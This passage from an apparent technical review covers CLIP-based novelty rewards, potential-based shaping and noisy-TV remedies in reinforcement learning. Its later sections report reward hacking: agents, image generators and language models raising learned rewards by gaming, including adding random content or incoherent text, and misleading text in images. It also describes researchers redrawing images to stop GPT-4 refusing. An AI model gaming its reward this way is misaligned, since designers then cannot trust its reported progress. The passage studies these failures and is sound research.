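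Each comparison in SENSEI's annotation cost $0.002 or $0.004, depending on the version of GPT-4, so 100,000 pairs for a MiniHack task cost about $200. For Robodesk, two versions of GPT-4 each judged 200,000 pairs from different camera angles, for about $1,200 in total, and Sancaktar and colleagues kept the 70% on which the two agreed. A set of 200,000 comparisons took about 40 minutes when spread over 200 processors. Exploration ran at 7.5 steps per second, compared with 10 for Plan2Explore, so a million steps take 37 hours with SENSEI and 28 with Plan2Explore.

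LAMP has no annotation costs, but it has to score every frame with R3M, and Adeniji and colleagues warn that a larger model could slow down pretraining. Pretraining for 100,000 steps took them 20 to 24 hours, and training on each task took another 16 to 19. GLANCE adds little computation to each training step, but only because its agent is already a large model. A small policy network like those in the CLIP experiments doesn't produce written predictions that the method could use.

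Such figures don't include the work Sancaktar and colleagues did to alter MiniHack's images. GPT-4 sometimes refused to compare the images and reported a content violation. They suspected the default character's horned helmet, which could be mistaken for satanic imagery, and redrew every character as a tourist in a Hawaiian shirt. GPT-4 also took the staircase at the entrance for the exit, so they painted floor over it.

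## When the intrinsic reward pulls the agent away from its task

A CLIP reward can measure novelty correctly and still lead an agent away from its task, because new states aren't always useful. Gupta and colleagues found that on some tasks, when they set the weight $\beta$ of the intrinsic reward too high, agents trained with either FoMoRL or RIDE kept producing more variety and failed to learn the task. The weights that worked were much smaller for FoMoRL (0.02 or 0.005) than for RIDE (0.1 or 0.5).

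### How much a detour can pay

Suppose two views are 0.9 apart in CLIP's embedding space, about as far as the corridor and the open door in the earlier example. An agent switches back and forth between them for 100 steps, so it arrives at each view 50 times. With FoMoRL's visit count, the agent collects

$$2 \times 0.9 \times \sum_{n=1}^{50} \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \approx 23$$

units of intrinsic reward. Without the count it would collect 90. Gupta and colleagues included the count to stop agents from swinging between two states in this way, but the count only makes swinging less profitable. The sum grows roughly as $2\sqrt{n}$, so an agent that swings four times as long still collects about twice as much.

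Whether the detour increases the agent's total reward depends on the weight on the intrinsic reward. The reward for reaching the goal is at most 1, and in the seven-room maze, where an episode allows 140 steps, each step of delay reduces it by 0.9/140, or about 0.0064. The last column of the table shows how many visits to each view add more intrinsic reward than is lost to the delay.

| Weight $\beta$ | Value of 100 steps of switching | Profitable visits to each view |
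|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.46 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 195 |

At a weight of 0.005, the agent does best to walk straight to the goal. At 0.02, it gains a little by delaying for 14 steps first. At 0.1, switching remains worthwhile for longer than the episode lasts, so the best policy under the combined reward hardly pursues the goal. FoMoRL worked at 0.005 and 0.02, the two weights that keep the detour short.

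The calculation ignores discounting and treats both views as new at the start. If one of them is the starting view and already has a count of 1, the total is about 22. The calculation also assumes embeddings of length 1, whereas FoMoRL uses CLIP's output unscaled. Switching between two views is also not the best detour available. An agent that wanders through 100 different views, each 0.2 from the last, collects 20 units, and the count never reduces the reward.

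RIDE could use larger weights because its distances were smaller. Its intrinsic reward for opening a door was about 0.05. At that scale, 100 steps of switching would earn a total of 0.13 with a weight of 0.1. A good weight for one encoder is therefore a poor guide to the right weight for another.

The right weight also changes during training. Before the agent first reaches the goal, it receives only the intrinsic reward, and a very small weight may not be enough to get it there. After that, the same weight may be large enough to keep the agent exploring instead of returning to the goal.

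### Rewards that cancel along a path

A researcher can lower the weight until the distraction stops, or let it shrink to zero during training, but either way the agent loses some of the guidance. Potential-based shaping changes the form of the extra reward instead. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and pays the agent

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for moving from $s$ to $s'$. In the key-and-door task, holding the key might have a potential of 0.5 and not holding it a potential of 0. Ignoring discounting, picking up the key then earns 0.5 and dropping it costs 0.5, so the agent gains nothing by doing this over and over.

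The same thing happens on any path. Each state in the middle of the path contributes its potential once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. The discounts match, so the two terms cancel and only the ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, trace this formula to a 1999 proof by Ng, Harada and Russell that such a reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. If $Q(s,a)$ is the best return the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, shaping changes it to $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. Because $\Phi(s)$ doesn't depend on the action, the same action is still best.

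In episodic tasks, the agent can influence where an episode ends, so the term for the final state needs separate treatment. A later extension solves this by setting the potential to zero at the last step.

The distance between two embeddings cannot take this form. A potential that pays for the way out must charge for the way back, while a distance is never negative and pays both ways. Discounting does not rescue it. The distance from view $A$ to view $B$ equals the distance from $B$ to $A$, so a matching potential would have to satisfy

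$$\gamma\Phi(B) - \Phi(A) = \gamma\Phi(A) - \Phi(B)$$

which is only possible if $\Phi(A) = \Phi(B)$. All states would then have the same potential, and every step would earn the same reward, including standing still. A distance pays 0 for standing still, so it would have to pay 0 for everything. Dividing by the visit count doesn't help, because the result is still never negative.

### Taking the reward back

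Forbes and colleagues restore the guarantee by letting the agent keep its intrinsic reward until the end of the episode and then deducting all of it. They call this potential-based intrinsic motivation, or PBIM. If $F_t$ is the weighted intrinsic reward at step $t$ of an episode with $N$ steps, the agent receives

$$F'_t = \begin{cases} F_t & \text{before the last step} \\ -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2} \gamma^{\,n+1-N} F_n & \text{at the last step} \end{cases}$$

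The powers of $\gamma$ scale up the early rewards so that the discounted total is exactly zero. An agent that earned 2.3 by switching between two views would lose the same discounted amount at the end, so it would gain nothing by delaying the goal. The method requires that an intrinsic reward never depend on later actions, which is true of FoMoRL, LSE-NGU and RND.

The final deduction can be very large. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an episode of 640 steps, the method multiplies a reward from the first step by about 600 before deducting it. Forbes and colleagues also warn that, because novelty rewards are almost always positive, the agent may first learn that the beginnings of episodes are good and the ends bad, even when the goal lies at the end. Their normalised version subtracts the running average from each intrinsic reward, so the final deduction is zero on average.

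Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, later allowed the deduction to come earlier. In generalised reward matching, or GRM, the designer chooses when the agent repays each reward, provided that it repays each one exactly once and never in advance. PBIM is the case in which everything falls due at the end. With a delay of $D$ steps, the reward in the middle of an episode is

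$$F'_t = F_t - \gamma^{-D} F_{t-D}$$

They also prove that every potential-based reward that preserves the optimal policies is equivalent to some GRM reward.

They tested these methods on an 8 by 8 version of the key-and-door task. The intrinsic reward was $\beta/n$ for the $n$th visit in an episode to a position, with separate counts for an agent carrying the key. For an agent about to reach the goal, waiting one more step reduces the discounted goal reward by $1 - \gamma$ and adds an intrinsic reward of $\beta/(n+1)$. Waiting never increases the return when $\beta = 0.005$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, but it does on the first three visits to a tile when $\beta = 0.025$ and $\gamma = 0.995$. The table shows the average episode length after training, where shorter is better, and the number of training steps in millions.

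| Intrinsic reward | Length, $\beta = 0.005$ | Training steps | Length, $\beta = 0.025$ | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 2.95 | failed | – |
| Visit reward, unchanged | 37.3 | 1.46 | 62.0 | 6.07 |
| PBIM | 37.1 | 2.29 | failed | – |
| PBIM, normalised | 36.4 | 1.67 | 51.2 | 1.26 |
| GRM, delay of 10 steps | 37.4 | 1.01 | 37.6 | 1.18 |
| GRM, delay of 1 step | 36.2 | 5.39 | 35.7 | 5.86 |

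With the larger weight, agents trained with the unchanged intrinsic reward took about 26 more steps per episode than the best agents. GRM with a delay of 10 steps removed nearly all of these extra steps and trained about five times as fast. The agent with no intrinsic reward failed in this setting, which also had a higher discount factor, so the intrinsic reward was helping agents find the goal as well as delaying them.

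In a second task, an agent had to walk along a cliff edge. Without any intrinsic reward, it quickly learned the shortest route. In the first of the two studies, adding RND distracted the agent so much that it never reached the goal, while normalised PBIM kept it on course. Neither study tried a CLIP reward. The proof covers CLIP rewards, but a distance between embeddings varies more erratically than a visit count, and the best delay may be different.

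### Potentials over what the agent knows

PBIM treats novelty as worthless once an episode ends, but *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) argues that what an agent learns in one episode is still useful in the next. The paper models learning itself as a decision problem, called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), in which each state consists of the agent's physical situation and its whole history of observations, actions and rewards.

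The value of such a state has two parts. The value of opportunity is what the agent could expect from its current position if it had learned nothing. The value of information is what the agent's history adds. Searching an empty section of a maze has informational value because it leaves less to search, whereas watching an hour of static has none. A novelty reward misdirects an agent when it encourages experiences with little value of either kind.

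Lidayan and colleagues then define potentials over histories:

$$F(h_t) = \gamma\,\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$$

If $\phi$ has an upper limit and never falls during training, the shaped reward provably stops distorting the final policy eventually. Within an episode, the shaping terms cancel except for the potential at the end. Because $\phi$ only rises and is bounded, its increases shrink towards zero, and so does the advantage it can give a bad policy. The proof doesn't establish how long this takes, and the reward can still mislead the agent before then.

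In a small example, an agent chooses among 100 levers, only one of which gives a reward. The potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried. With an extra reward based on this potential, the agent tried more levers than an agent without any extra reward and still settled on the correct one. But a reward for varied behaviour kept the agent switching between the correct lever and others.

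FoMoRL's reward does not fit the theorem because it resets every episode. A CLIP-based potential that would fit is the number of distinct embedding clusters the agent has encountered over all of training. This number can only rise, and it is bounded if the designer fixes the clusters in advance. But it would measure lifetime novelty, which faded too early in the mazes that change every episode.

### What the guarantee costs

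These proofs all concern the optimal policy, which an agent may never find. In the key-and-door task, normalised PBIM left the optimal policies unchanged, but the trained agent took about 51 steps while others took 36. Ordinary PBIM failed altogether at the larger weight, as did one of the three settings with a one-step delay and no normalisation.

Forbes and colleagues explain the trade-off by the delay between giving the agent an intrinsic reward and subtracting it again. If the delay is short, the agent quickly learns that novelty gains it nothing and may stop exploring before it has found the goal. A longer delay preserves the incentive for longer, but the agent then has to connect a large deduction with actions it took much earlier. A delay of one step also leaves little to guide the agent, since neighbouring steps usually earn similar rewards and subtracting one from the next gives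 almost zero.

Mountain Car, a standard test problem, shows a safe reward that does not help. A car in a valley is too weak to drive straight up to the goal and must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. Lidayan and colleagues compared three extra rewards based on the car's distance from the bottom of the valley:

- Paying for the current distance got the car further uphill early in training, but it ended up avoiding the goal so that it could go on collecting the reward.
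- Using the current distance as an ordinary potential preserved the optimal policy but didn't speed up learning, possibly because the car had to repay its reward whenever it rolled back.
- Using the greatest distance reached so far in training as a potential over histories led the car to the goal sooner, and it kept going there.

The third reward works because the agent is no longer penalized for rolling back. Designing it also required knowing that distance from the bottom matters in this problem. A general measure of novelty doesn't include that knowledge, so giving it the same form would make it safer but no more relevant to the task.

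Actual training systems also don't always meet the theory's assumptions. Bahrpeyma notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that the classical guarantee applies to a potential that does not change over time, while novelty diminishes as the agent learns. It is not known how fast a shaping reward can change without making learning unstable. The cancellation also requires the intrinsic and extrinsic returns to use the same discount factor and episode boundaries, so it would not hold for an RND agent whose intrinsic return continues from one episode into the next.

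### A ball in place of a television

The noisy TV is the extreme case of misdirection, and Tam and colleagues expect captions to keep its static from distracting an agent. Only Gupta and colleagues have directly tested a CLIP reward with something called a noisy TV. In their seven-room maze, FoMoRL scored 0.74 and RIDE scored 0.70.

Those scores provide little evidence about the role of language, because each is within 0.02 of the same method's score without the TV. The TV slowed learning, however. FoMoRL took 19 million frames instead of 7 million, and RIDE took 20 million instead of 15 million. This removed nearly all of FoMoRL's lead in speed, the opposite of what one would expect if CLIP's embeddings were unaffected by the TV.

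The TV in this maze was also only a ball that changed colour when the agent took a particular action. Gupta and colleagues' caption test suggests that CLIP distinguishes colours in these grids, so a change of colour should count as a change in meaning when the reward is calculated. But a ball has only a few colours, so the same states soon recur and the visit count reduces the reward for them.

Static might still reward a FoMoRL agent. Suppose CLIP gives any two frames of static a similarity of 0.98, which makes them 0.2 apart. If the system counts raw images, every frame has a count of 1, and 100 frames give a total reward of 20, nearly as much as the 100 steps of switching. An embedding would have to treat the frames as almost identical to make static unattractive. Flickering patterns did not get the top scores in Kumar and colleagues' search for artificial life, which gives some indirect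 hope of this.

A television that shows varied real scenes is worse, because CLIP's training separates the embeddings of scenes such as a beach, a kitchen and a football match. If two unrelated scenes have a similarity of 0.5, their embeddings are 1.0 apart, so 100 channel changes give the agent 100 units of intrinsic reward, or 2 at FoMoRL's weight of 0.02. A better encoder would not remove the attraction, because the scenes differ in meaning. An episodic memory like LSE-NGU's helps only once the scenes begin to resemble earlier ones.

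No study has tested a CLIP reward with such a television, but Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) tested three older rewards in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*. They added an action to *Space Invaders* and *Mario* that replaced the next frame with random photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. The photographs trapped agents rewarded for errors in predicting pixels, agents rewarded for errors in predicting features they can influence, and agents rewarded for RND novelty. RND had avoided simpler traps in earlier work, and Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that it fails when the trap contains many new images.

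### Subtracting what nobody could predict

One remedy is to separate the two kinds of uncertainty that contribute to prediction error. Epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the agent collects more data, so it is a reason to explore. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, and more data doesn't reduce it.

The aleatoric mapping agent has a network with two outputs, one that predicts the next observation and one that predicts how far off the first will be. The reward is the actual squared error minus the expected one:

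$$r^i_t = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\left[(s_{t+1,j} - \hat s_{t+1,j})^2 - \eta\,\hat\sigma^2_{t+1,j}\right]$$

Here $D$ is the number of values in an observation, $\hat s$ the prediction, $\hat\sigma^2$ the predicted variance and $\eta$ a weight. For a pixel that is 0 or 1 at random, the best prediction is 0.5, which always gives a squared error of 0.25. Once the predicted variance reaches 0.25, the pixel adds no reward when $\eta = 1$. Mavor-Parker and colleagues set $\eta$ to 2 in the two games, so noise whose variance had been learned reduced the agent's reward.

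In MiniGrid mazes of four and six rooms, an ordinary prediction-error agent visited far fewer states when one of its actions filled about half its view with random values. The aleatoric agent was almost unaffected. It also did much better than all three older rewards in *Mario* and *Space Invaders* with the photographs, but RND and the feature-based reward did better than it without them.

The subtraction isn't always accurate either. Early in training, the second output may learn to predict a large error in a place that is merely unfamiliar, so the reward discourages the agent from exploring where it could learn something. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a clean separation, and that the estimates may be least reliable in new territory.

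The game *Bank Heist* also contains a distraction that researchers did not add. The player drives through mazes and robs banks, which move to random places whenever the car leaves a maze and returns. An agent rewarded for prediction errors kept leaving and re-entering while dropping dynamite, because the bank locations and the explosions were both hard to predict. Its game score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car. The aleatoric version of the agent covered more of the maze but scored lower. A high score therefore does not prove that an agent has explored, and avoiding a distraction does not necessarily bring an agent closer to its goal.

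### Paying for progress

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, pay the agent for improving its predictions, so they don't need to estimate how much of an error is random. In their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), one network predicts the next observation. A second network predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is

$$r^i_t = g(o_t, a_t) - \log \mathrm{MSE}_t$$

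where $g$ is the second network's estimate of the earlier log error and $\mathrm{MSE}_t$ is the current mean squared error. If an update halves the error for some transition, the reward is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the error stays at 0.25 because the outcome is random, the reward is zero on average. The second network matters because a single earlier error on a random transition could be high or low by luck, whereas its estimate is an average.

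Hou and colleagues first compared the rewards on pairs of handwritten digits, where a 0 always led to the same 0 and a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The LPM reward for both kinds of pair reached zero after about 150 training steps. The aleatoric agent's reward took about 400 steps and was higher for the random pairs for a while. A third method, EDT, rewards distance from an episodic memory, as LSE-NGU does, but measures that distance in time instead of meaning. It continued to give the random pairs a higher reward.

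They then tested seven methods in a 3D maze with 2,176 reachable states. With no noise, EDT did best, reaching 1,276 states, while LPM reached about 1,269, a figure inferred from its published average. LPM led when one wall showed random pixels (1,434 states) and when an idle action displayed random CIFAR-10 photographs (1,340). The photographs are the closest case to a television showing real scenes, and they especially hurt the distance-based methods.

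One version of Mountain Car had an extra action that froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers. The table gives the share of the state space that each agent covered, averaged over five runs.

| Reward for | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between networks | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Distance to a memory (EDT) | 82.2% | 53.5% |
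| RND error | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error minus expected noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Error in controllable features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

LPM lost the least coverage when noise was added, but several methods covered more than LPM without noise. With noise, LPM led network disagreement by 6 points, while its results varied between runs with a standard deviation of 14.6. LPM looks like a sensible choice when a designer expects noise, and less so when the environment is predictable.

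Lidayan and colleagues derive a related remedy from their theory. They split a prediction-error reward into two potentials. The first is a fixed model's error in the current state, and changes in this error cancel out when the agent returns to the same state. The second is the learning model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of examples, which stops rising once there is nothing more to learn. An agent in front of the television gains no lasting reward from either. The designer may replace the fixed model and the examples, but only between episodes.

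Either approach could use CLIP. A network could predict the next CLIP embedding, and the agent could receive a reward as those predictions improve. Random channel changes would then earn the agent no reward in the long run, however different the scenes. But a television that repeats one long film would still provide reward until the network had learned to predict the film. These remedies deal with randomness but not with predictable distractions, which can be just as irrelevant to the task.

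### One policy to explore and another to keep

A designer can also accept that the exploring agent will get distracted and train another policy for the task, as SENSEI and the full NGU do. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* goes further by using entirely separate networks for language models that solve mathematics problems. It trains them in four stages:

1. An explorer model learns with a reward for correct answers plus a novelty reward.
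2. A filter keeps only its correct solutions that finish within the length limit and contain no repeated loops, and then picks the shortest one for each problem.
3. A separate student model learns to imitate these solutions.
4. The student continues training with a reward for correct answers alone.

The full method repeats these stages over several rounds, each starting from the latest student. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems, with the same number of reinforcement learning updates in each column.

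| Model | Correctness reward only | Novelty added directly | Explorer and student, one round | Explorer and student, several rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 45.6% | 45.1% | 48.9% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.6% | 62.2% | 64.7% | 66.5% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 29.6% | 29.2% | 32.2% | 34.8% |

Adding a novelty reward to a single model's training slightly lowered its accuracy, but the same kind of reward helped when only the explorer received it. The student also kept its general knowledge, while the single model with a novelty reward fell somewhat below its starting point on tests of other abilities. On one set of competition problems, the full procedure scored 52.8%. Removing either the filter or the final stage lowered the score to about 49.8%, just below the score from ordinary training.

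Part of this should carry over to an agent with a CLIP reward. The final policy would never receive the intrinsic reward, so a high weight on that reward could not change which behaviour is best for it, and the designer could choose the weight solely to improve exploration. Picking the shortest successful path would also remove most of the explorer's detours if the explorer can attempt the same maze several times. In MiniGrid, the system would have to store and reuse some mazes. Protecting general knowledge matters less for a small policy that starts with none.

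The larger difference is how often the explorer succeeds. The language models could already solve many of the problems before training, and the explorer received its novelty reward only for correct answers. When every answer could earn the reward, training became unstable because the model could collect it by writing novel nonsense. An agent in a large maze may have no successful episodes at first, so it must receive the novelty reward on failed attempts too, which exposes it to every distraction described above. If it spends its episodes in front of the television, the filter will have no successful episodes to pass on.

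## Whether an agent can raise the reward without exploring

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) defines reward hacking as training that raises a substitute reward while the true objective gets worse. An exploration reward can fail this way through gaming, where the agent raises the reward without exploring, or through misdirection, where it explores but finds nothing useful for the task.

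| What the agent can use | Misdirection | Gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms | It searches every corner of a cellar that has nothing to do with the task | It stays in the hall with its camera against the wall, where tiny movements change the embedding |
| Toys | It picks up each toy in the house, although the task is to find a door | It rearranges the same three toys so that no arrangement ever repeats |
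| Words | It walks along a street and looks at every shop sign | It writes one new word after another on a notepad |

One way to tell whether an agent has gamed the reward or been misdirected by it is to show a person what the agent saw before and after earning the reward, and ask whether it reached anything new. If the person says no, the agent has gamed the reward. If the person says yes but the discovery doesn't help with the task, the reward has misdirected the agent. A television that shows real scenes is a borderline case, because the images are new but the agent is still in the same room. Whether watching it counts as gaming depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to find new images or new places.

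There seems to be no published study of agents gaming a CLIP novelty reward. The closest observation comes from Gupta and colleagues. In large mazes, their agents collected reward by moving from cell to cell within their small field of view, which used up most of each episode before they could reach the goal. All the evidence below is indirect, because it comes from other rewards or from CLIP's behaviour on still images.

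### Repeats that the count misses

FoMoRL needs its visit count to reduce the reward for repeated transitions. Henaff and colleagues tested the importance of such counts by removing the episodic count from RIDE, NovelD and AGAC, which rewards a policy for differing from a second network that imitates it. All three methods then failed to learn on a MiniGrid task with five random seeds.

A count fails when it registers a repeated view as new. If a visible clock makes every raw image unique, an agent that alternates between two views for 100 steps would earn the full 90 units from the earlier example instead of 23.

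The agent can also create new states by rearranging objects. Three different toys on 20 free tiles can be arranged in 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways, far more than an agent could try in an episode of a few hundred steps. A count of exact states would treat each new arrangement as a first visit. A CLIP-based reward would depend on how far the embedding moves, which may be very little.

*Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (2026) requires that a state never count as new again once an agent has visited it, which rules out such tricks. Its agents explore software through a graphical interface and earn a reward when an action runs program code that no earlier action has run. The record of which code has run is kept when the browser returns to the start page. A click that only changes the picture earns nothing, because the novelty measure does not depend on the picture.

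FoMoRL and the LSE-NGU of Tam and colleagues do not meet this condition because their rewards reset with every episode, so an agent can raise the reward again in the next episode with any trick it discovers.

### Views unlike any captioned photograph

Wang and colleagues report that a high substitute reward usually indicates real quality early in training, but that strong optimisation then pushes the system towards cases that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where a high reward no longer reliably indicates quality. They also list exploiting the camera angle as one way a robot or simulated agent can interfere with how its evaluator observes it.

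Few of the captioned pictures in CLIP's training data are likely to show a wall from five centimetres away, or the inside of a table that a simulated camera has passed through, so there is little reason to expect sensible distances between CLIP's embeddings of such images. An agent could earn reward by sliding along a wall if the embeddings of two almost blank close-ups happen to lie far apart. If they lie close together, the agent will earn little reward there and leave. Nobody seems to have measured which happens with a CLIP novelty reward.

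### Words and pictures within the view

Written words in an image can make CLIP misidentify an object. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows a photograph of a cat that CLIP labels a goose because the word "Goose" is printed across it. The effect is common among related models. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark in which 99 vision-language models lost 26% of their accuracy on average when images contained misleading text.

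Liu and colleagues traced the effect to particular attention heads, the parts of the encoder that gather information from different patches of an image. They broke each head's output into simpler features and collected the images that activated each feature. Images that activated an object feature looked alike, for instance a set of Siamese cats, while images that activated a writing feature had little in common except similar lettering. They also estimated how strongly each feature depended on the patches that contained text.

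They then shifted the attention of the text-reading heads away from the image patches. Across five versions of CLIP and four sets of pictures with misleading words, this improved accuracy by up to 46.9%, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary images by at most 1%. Since this change affects only the image encoder, the words must be altering the image embedding. A reward like FoMoRL's, which never uses the text encoder, is therefore also vulnerable to misleading words.

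These tests measured classification, so how much a new word would add to a novelty reward is unknown. If each new word on a screen moved the embedding by 0.3, an agent that could change the word at every step would collect 30 units of novelty reward in 100 steps. At FoMoRL's weight of 0.02, that would be 0.6, more than half the maximum task reward. Pictures on the screen would probably move the embedding further, as in the television example.

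This route requires something in the environment that the agent can write on or switch. MiniGrid has no text, and neither 2022 study describes a way for the agent to write, so the published results provide no evidence about it. An agent that operates a computer always has text and pictures it can control.

### Rewards for matching a description

Several groups have trained agents on the other kind of CLIP reward, the similarity between an image and a description of the goal. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (*Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, 2023) rewarded a simulated humanoid for matching descriptions such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". A person watched 100 attempts at each task and counted each as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half the time.

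The robot succeeded every time on five of eight tasks, including kneeling, the splits and the lotus position. It managed "hands on hips" in 64% of attempts and never stood on one leg or crossed its arms. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect CLIP cannot distinguish crossed arms or hands on hips from ordinary standing. They also think the robot may be unable to stand on one leg because its feet are round.

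The robot learned to kneel in 100% of attempts with the largest public CLIP model at the time, and in none with three smaller ones. Agreement between the reward and human labels improved steadily with model size, so the jump from 0 to 100% would have been hard to predict from that agreement. Realistic colours and textures raised success at kneeling from 36 to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%.

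These results are some evidence against reward gaming. For each of the eight tasks, Rocamonde and colleagues evaluated the version of the agent with the highest CLIP reward, where gaming should be easiest to see. Five of those agents did what the sentence described. But one of the researchers rated all the agents' behaviour, and the team leaves the effect of stronger optimisation to future work. They also call for independent monitoring of agents trained this way.

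Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, looked for gaming more directly by recording the true reward alongside the CLIP reward. Their system compares the current image with the requested goal $l$ and with a set of other goals, and turns the similarities into a probability:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{f(o_t)\cdot g(l)/\tau}}{\sum_{l'} e^{f(o_t)\cdot g(l')/\tau}}$$

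Here $f$ and $g$ are the image and text encoders, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the probability responds to differences in similarity. If $p_t$ exceeds a threshold, the agent receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. Otherwise it receives 0.

Baumli and colleagues trained agents with a CLIP reward to find, lift and place objects in a simulated house, or to open apps on an Android phone. The CLIP reward and the true reward rose together, with a steady gap between them. Within their training budget, they never saw the true reward fall while the CLIP reward kept rising. Larger encoders, from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, gave more accurate rewards and better agents. Ending the episode once the agent got a reward of 1 probably helped too, because an agent that fooled the encoder could not stay in the misjudged state and keep collecting the reward.

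### False rewards that mislead the agent

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, found much more trouble with matching rewards. They fine-tuned CLIP and a video version of it on expert play, then altered pairs of recordings and instructions so that the recordings no longer fulfilled the instructions. They played recordings backwards, added "do not" to instructions, swapped the order of two tasks, or cut out one of the tasks. The models still gave the altered pairs high scores.

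Agents trained on these rewards received them across large parts of the environment. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, they earned reward even for falling off cliffs. The following table compares Pixl2R, one of the matching rewards, with DEIR, a novelty reward that does not use CLIP. Higher scores are better.

| Reward added to the task reward | *Montezuma's Revenge* | MiniGrid | *Crafter* |
|---|---|---|---|
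| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty (DEIR) | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Matching | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Matching and novelty | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Matching paid once, and novelty | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

The agent did worse with the matching reward alone than with no added reward in all three games. In MiniGrid, the novelty reward alone raised the agent's score, but combining it with the matching reward left the score lower than with no added reward. The novelty reward was more robust here, although it did not depend on CLIP's matching scores.

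To find out which reward errors hurt learning more, Huang and colleagues built a perfect reward and introduced errors in two ways. One version sometimes failed to reward a completed step. The other rewarded every completed step but also gave a single reward of 0.1 at certain irrelevant places. These false rewards hurt learning more than the missing ones, even though they were small and given only once. The comparison isn't quite even, because a given percentage of a map covers many more places than the same percentage of a short list of steps.

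Their remedy, BiMI, produced the last row of the table. It pays for an instruction only once, when the similarity exceeds a threshold $\hat q$ that they set from known correct examples:

$$r = \max\big(\mathbf{1}[p \ge \hat q] - \bar p,\ 0\big)$$

The term $\bar p$ is the share of recent steps on which the model judged the instruction fulfilled. If that happens on 40% of steps, the reward drops to 0.6, because such a frequent signal is suspect. With novelty added, BiMI gave a real gain in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In MiniGrid it did little more than undo the harm, and in *Crafter* the agent still scored lower than an agent with no added reward.

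A newer type of reward model has the same weakness. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-VL, a language model that accepts video as input, to classify each of a robot's attempts as a success or failure when the attempt ended. When the task was to fit a nut onto a peg, the predicted reward rose during training over five seeds, but the robot never completed the task. The model often classified an attempt as successful once the robot had picked up the nut.

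Demo2Reward tunes the judge's written instructions before the robot starts learning. A second model reads the judge's mistakes on a few demonstrations and proposes a new wording, which the system keeps if it raises the judge's score. The score is the share of failures judged correctly plus 0.01 times the share of successes judged correctly, so it prioritises avoiding false rewards. On a task of moving a can, tuning on three demonstrations cut false positives from 26.1% to 0, but the share of real successes the judge recognised also fell, from 100% to 68.8%.

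Gumbsch and colleagues measured those rates on the same demonstrations they used for tuning, so the 0 is probably too low. But robots trained with the tuned judge also did better, including a physical robot that learned to put a lid on a pot.

### Image generators and language models

A program that generates images can game a CLIP-based reward more easily than a robot can, because it controls every pixel. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro separately on several rewards, including HPS, a version of CLIP fine-tuned to predict which images people prefer. Training on HPS raised the HPS score and a separate beauty score, but lowered measures of whether the picture contained the right things. The pictures also became garish and oversaturated.

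Every reward tested also let through distorted objects, such as duplicated limbs or bent tennis rackets. In 202 pairs of one clean and one distorted image, HPS scored the clean image higher in only 108, which is close to chance. Training on HPS together with an object detector reduced the problems but did not remove them.

However, training against an imperfect CLIP-based reward can produce real progress even while the model games the reward. On a separate benchmark, the generator trained on HPS improved from 0.278 to 0.359 overall and from 0.355 to 0.452 on realism. Adding a reward that penalises distortions raised realism to 0.576.

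Training language models to give varied answers is closer to exploration, since the reward for variety has no target either. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, rewarded a model for answers with different embeddings. When the only other reward was for a correct final answer, the model learned to answer correctly and then add random content, which made the embeddings differ more.

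*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar exploit. When wrong answers could also earn the diversity reward, answers became extremely long and test accuracy dropped. A length penalty stopped the answers from growing, but accuracy stayed poor. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that a model can raise some novelty scores by writing incoherent text.

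### How far the evidence carries over

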